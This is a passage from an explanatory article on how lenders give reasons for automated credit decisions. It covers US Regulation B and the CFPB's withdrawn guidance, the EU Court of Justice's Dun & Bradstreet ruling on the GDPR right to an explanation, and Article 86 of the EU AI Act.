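(Utilisation is the share of available credit that the applicant is using.) A letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case. But when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the fraud filter, that ranking would leave both out of the letter.

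Regulation B doesn't prescribe the grouping either. Its sample form lists reasons such as "length of employment", but lenders may use others. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that a large Shapley value for a group of columns about revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem is high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. An applicant would respond differently to each. The paper adds that scores that sum exactly to the difference from a reference applicant don't show that the reference was appropriate.

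The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in a 2022 circular that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms, and it issued a second circular on these notices in 2023. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau withdrew both in a mass withdrawal of guidance that took effect on May 12, 2025. The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* includes the 2022 circular. The notice, as quoted by the trade association America's Credit Unions, states that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final" but that nobody at the bureau should enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

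Withdrawing the circulars did not change the statute, Regulation B or its official interpretation. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed from Regulation B the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the duty to notify applicants in place. A lender with a complex model must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons, but has less official advice on how to find them.

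### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, nobody knew exactly what this required, and they expected the EU's Court of Justice to decide.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too weak. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. If the company claims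 that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The judgment names no explanation method, baseline or way of grouping data. It does suggest that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Querying the model directly gives this information, but a feature attribution generally doesn't. Even so, *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, included a SHAP chart for a refused credit applicant. The chart divided the gap between the average "bad credit" score of 0.30 and the applicant's 0.68 among the features.

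A bank writing a what-if statement must also choose which figures to vary and by how much, and it could pick changes that make the model look good. But anyone with access to the model can check the statement with one query. The requirement to describe what the company actually did also counts against a surrogate with low fidelity, because the surrogate's formula played no part in the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a separate right to people significantly affected by a decision that rests on the output of a high-risk AI system. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The right applies only where other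 EU law doesn't already provide it, so in many loan cases the GDPR will come first.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, including the rules defining which systems are high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, these rules would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not postpone Article 86, but the article depends on the definition of high-risk systems, so a delay could leave it with little practical effect until that definition applies.

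The phrase "main elements of the decision" is as open to interpretation as "principal reasons". Article 86 doesn't specify whether income and debt are two elements or one, what a lender should compare them with, or how to calculate which is the main one. Unlike the American interpretation, it gives no examples.
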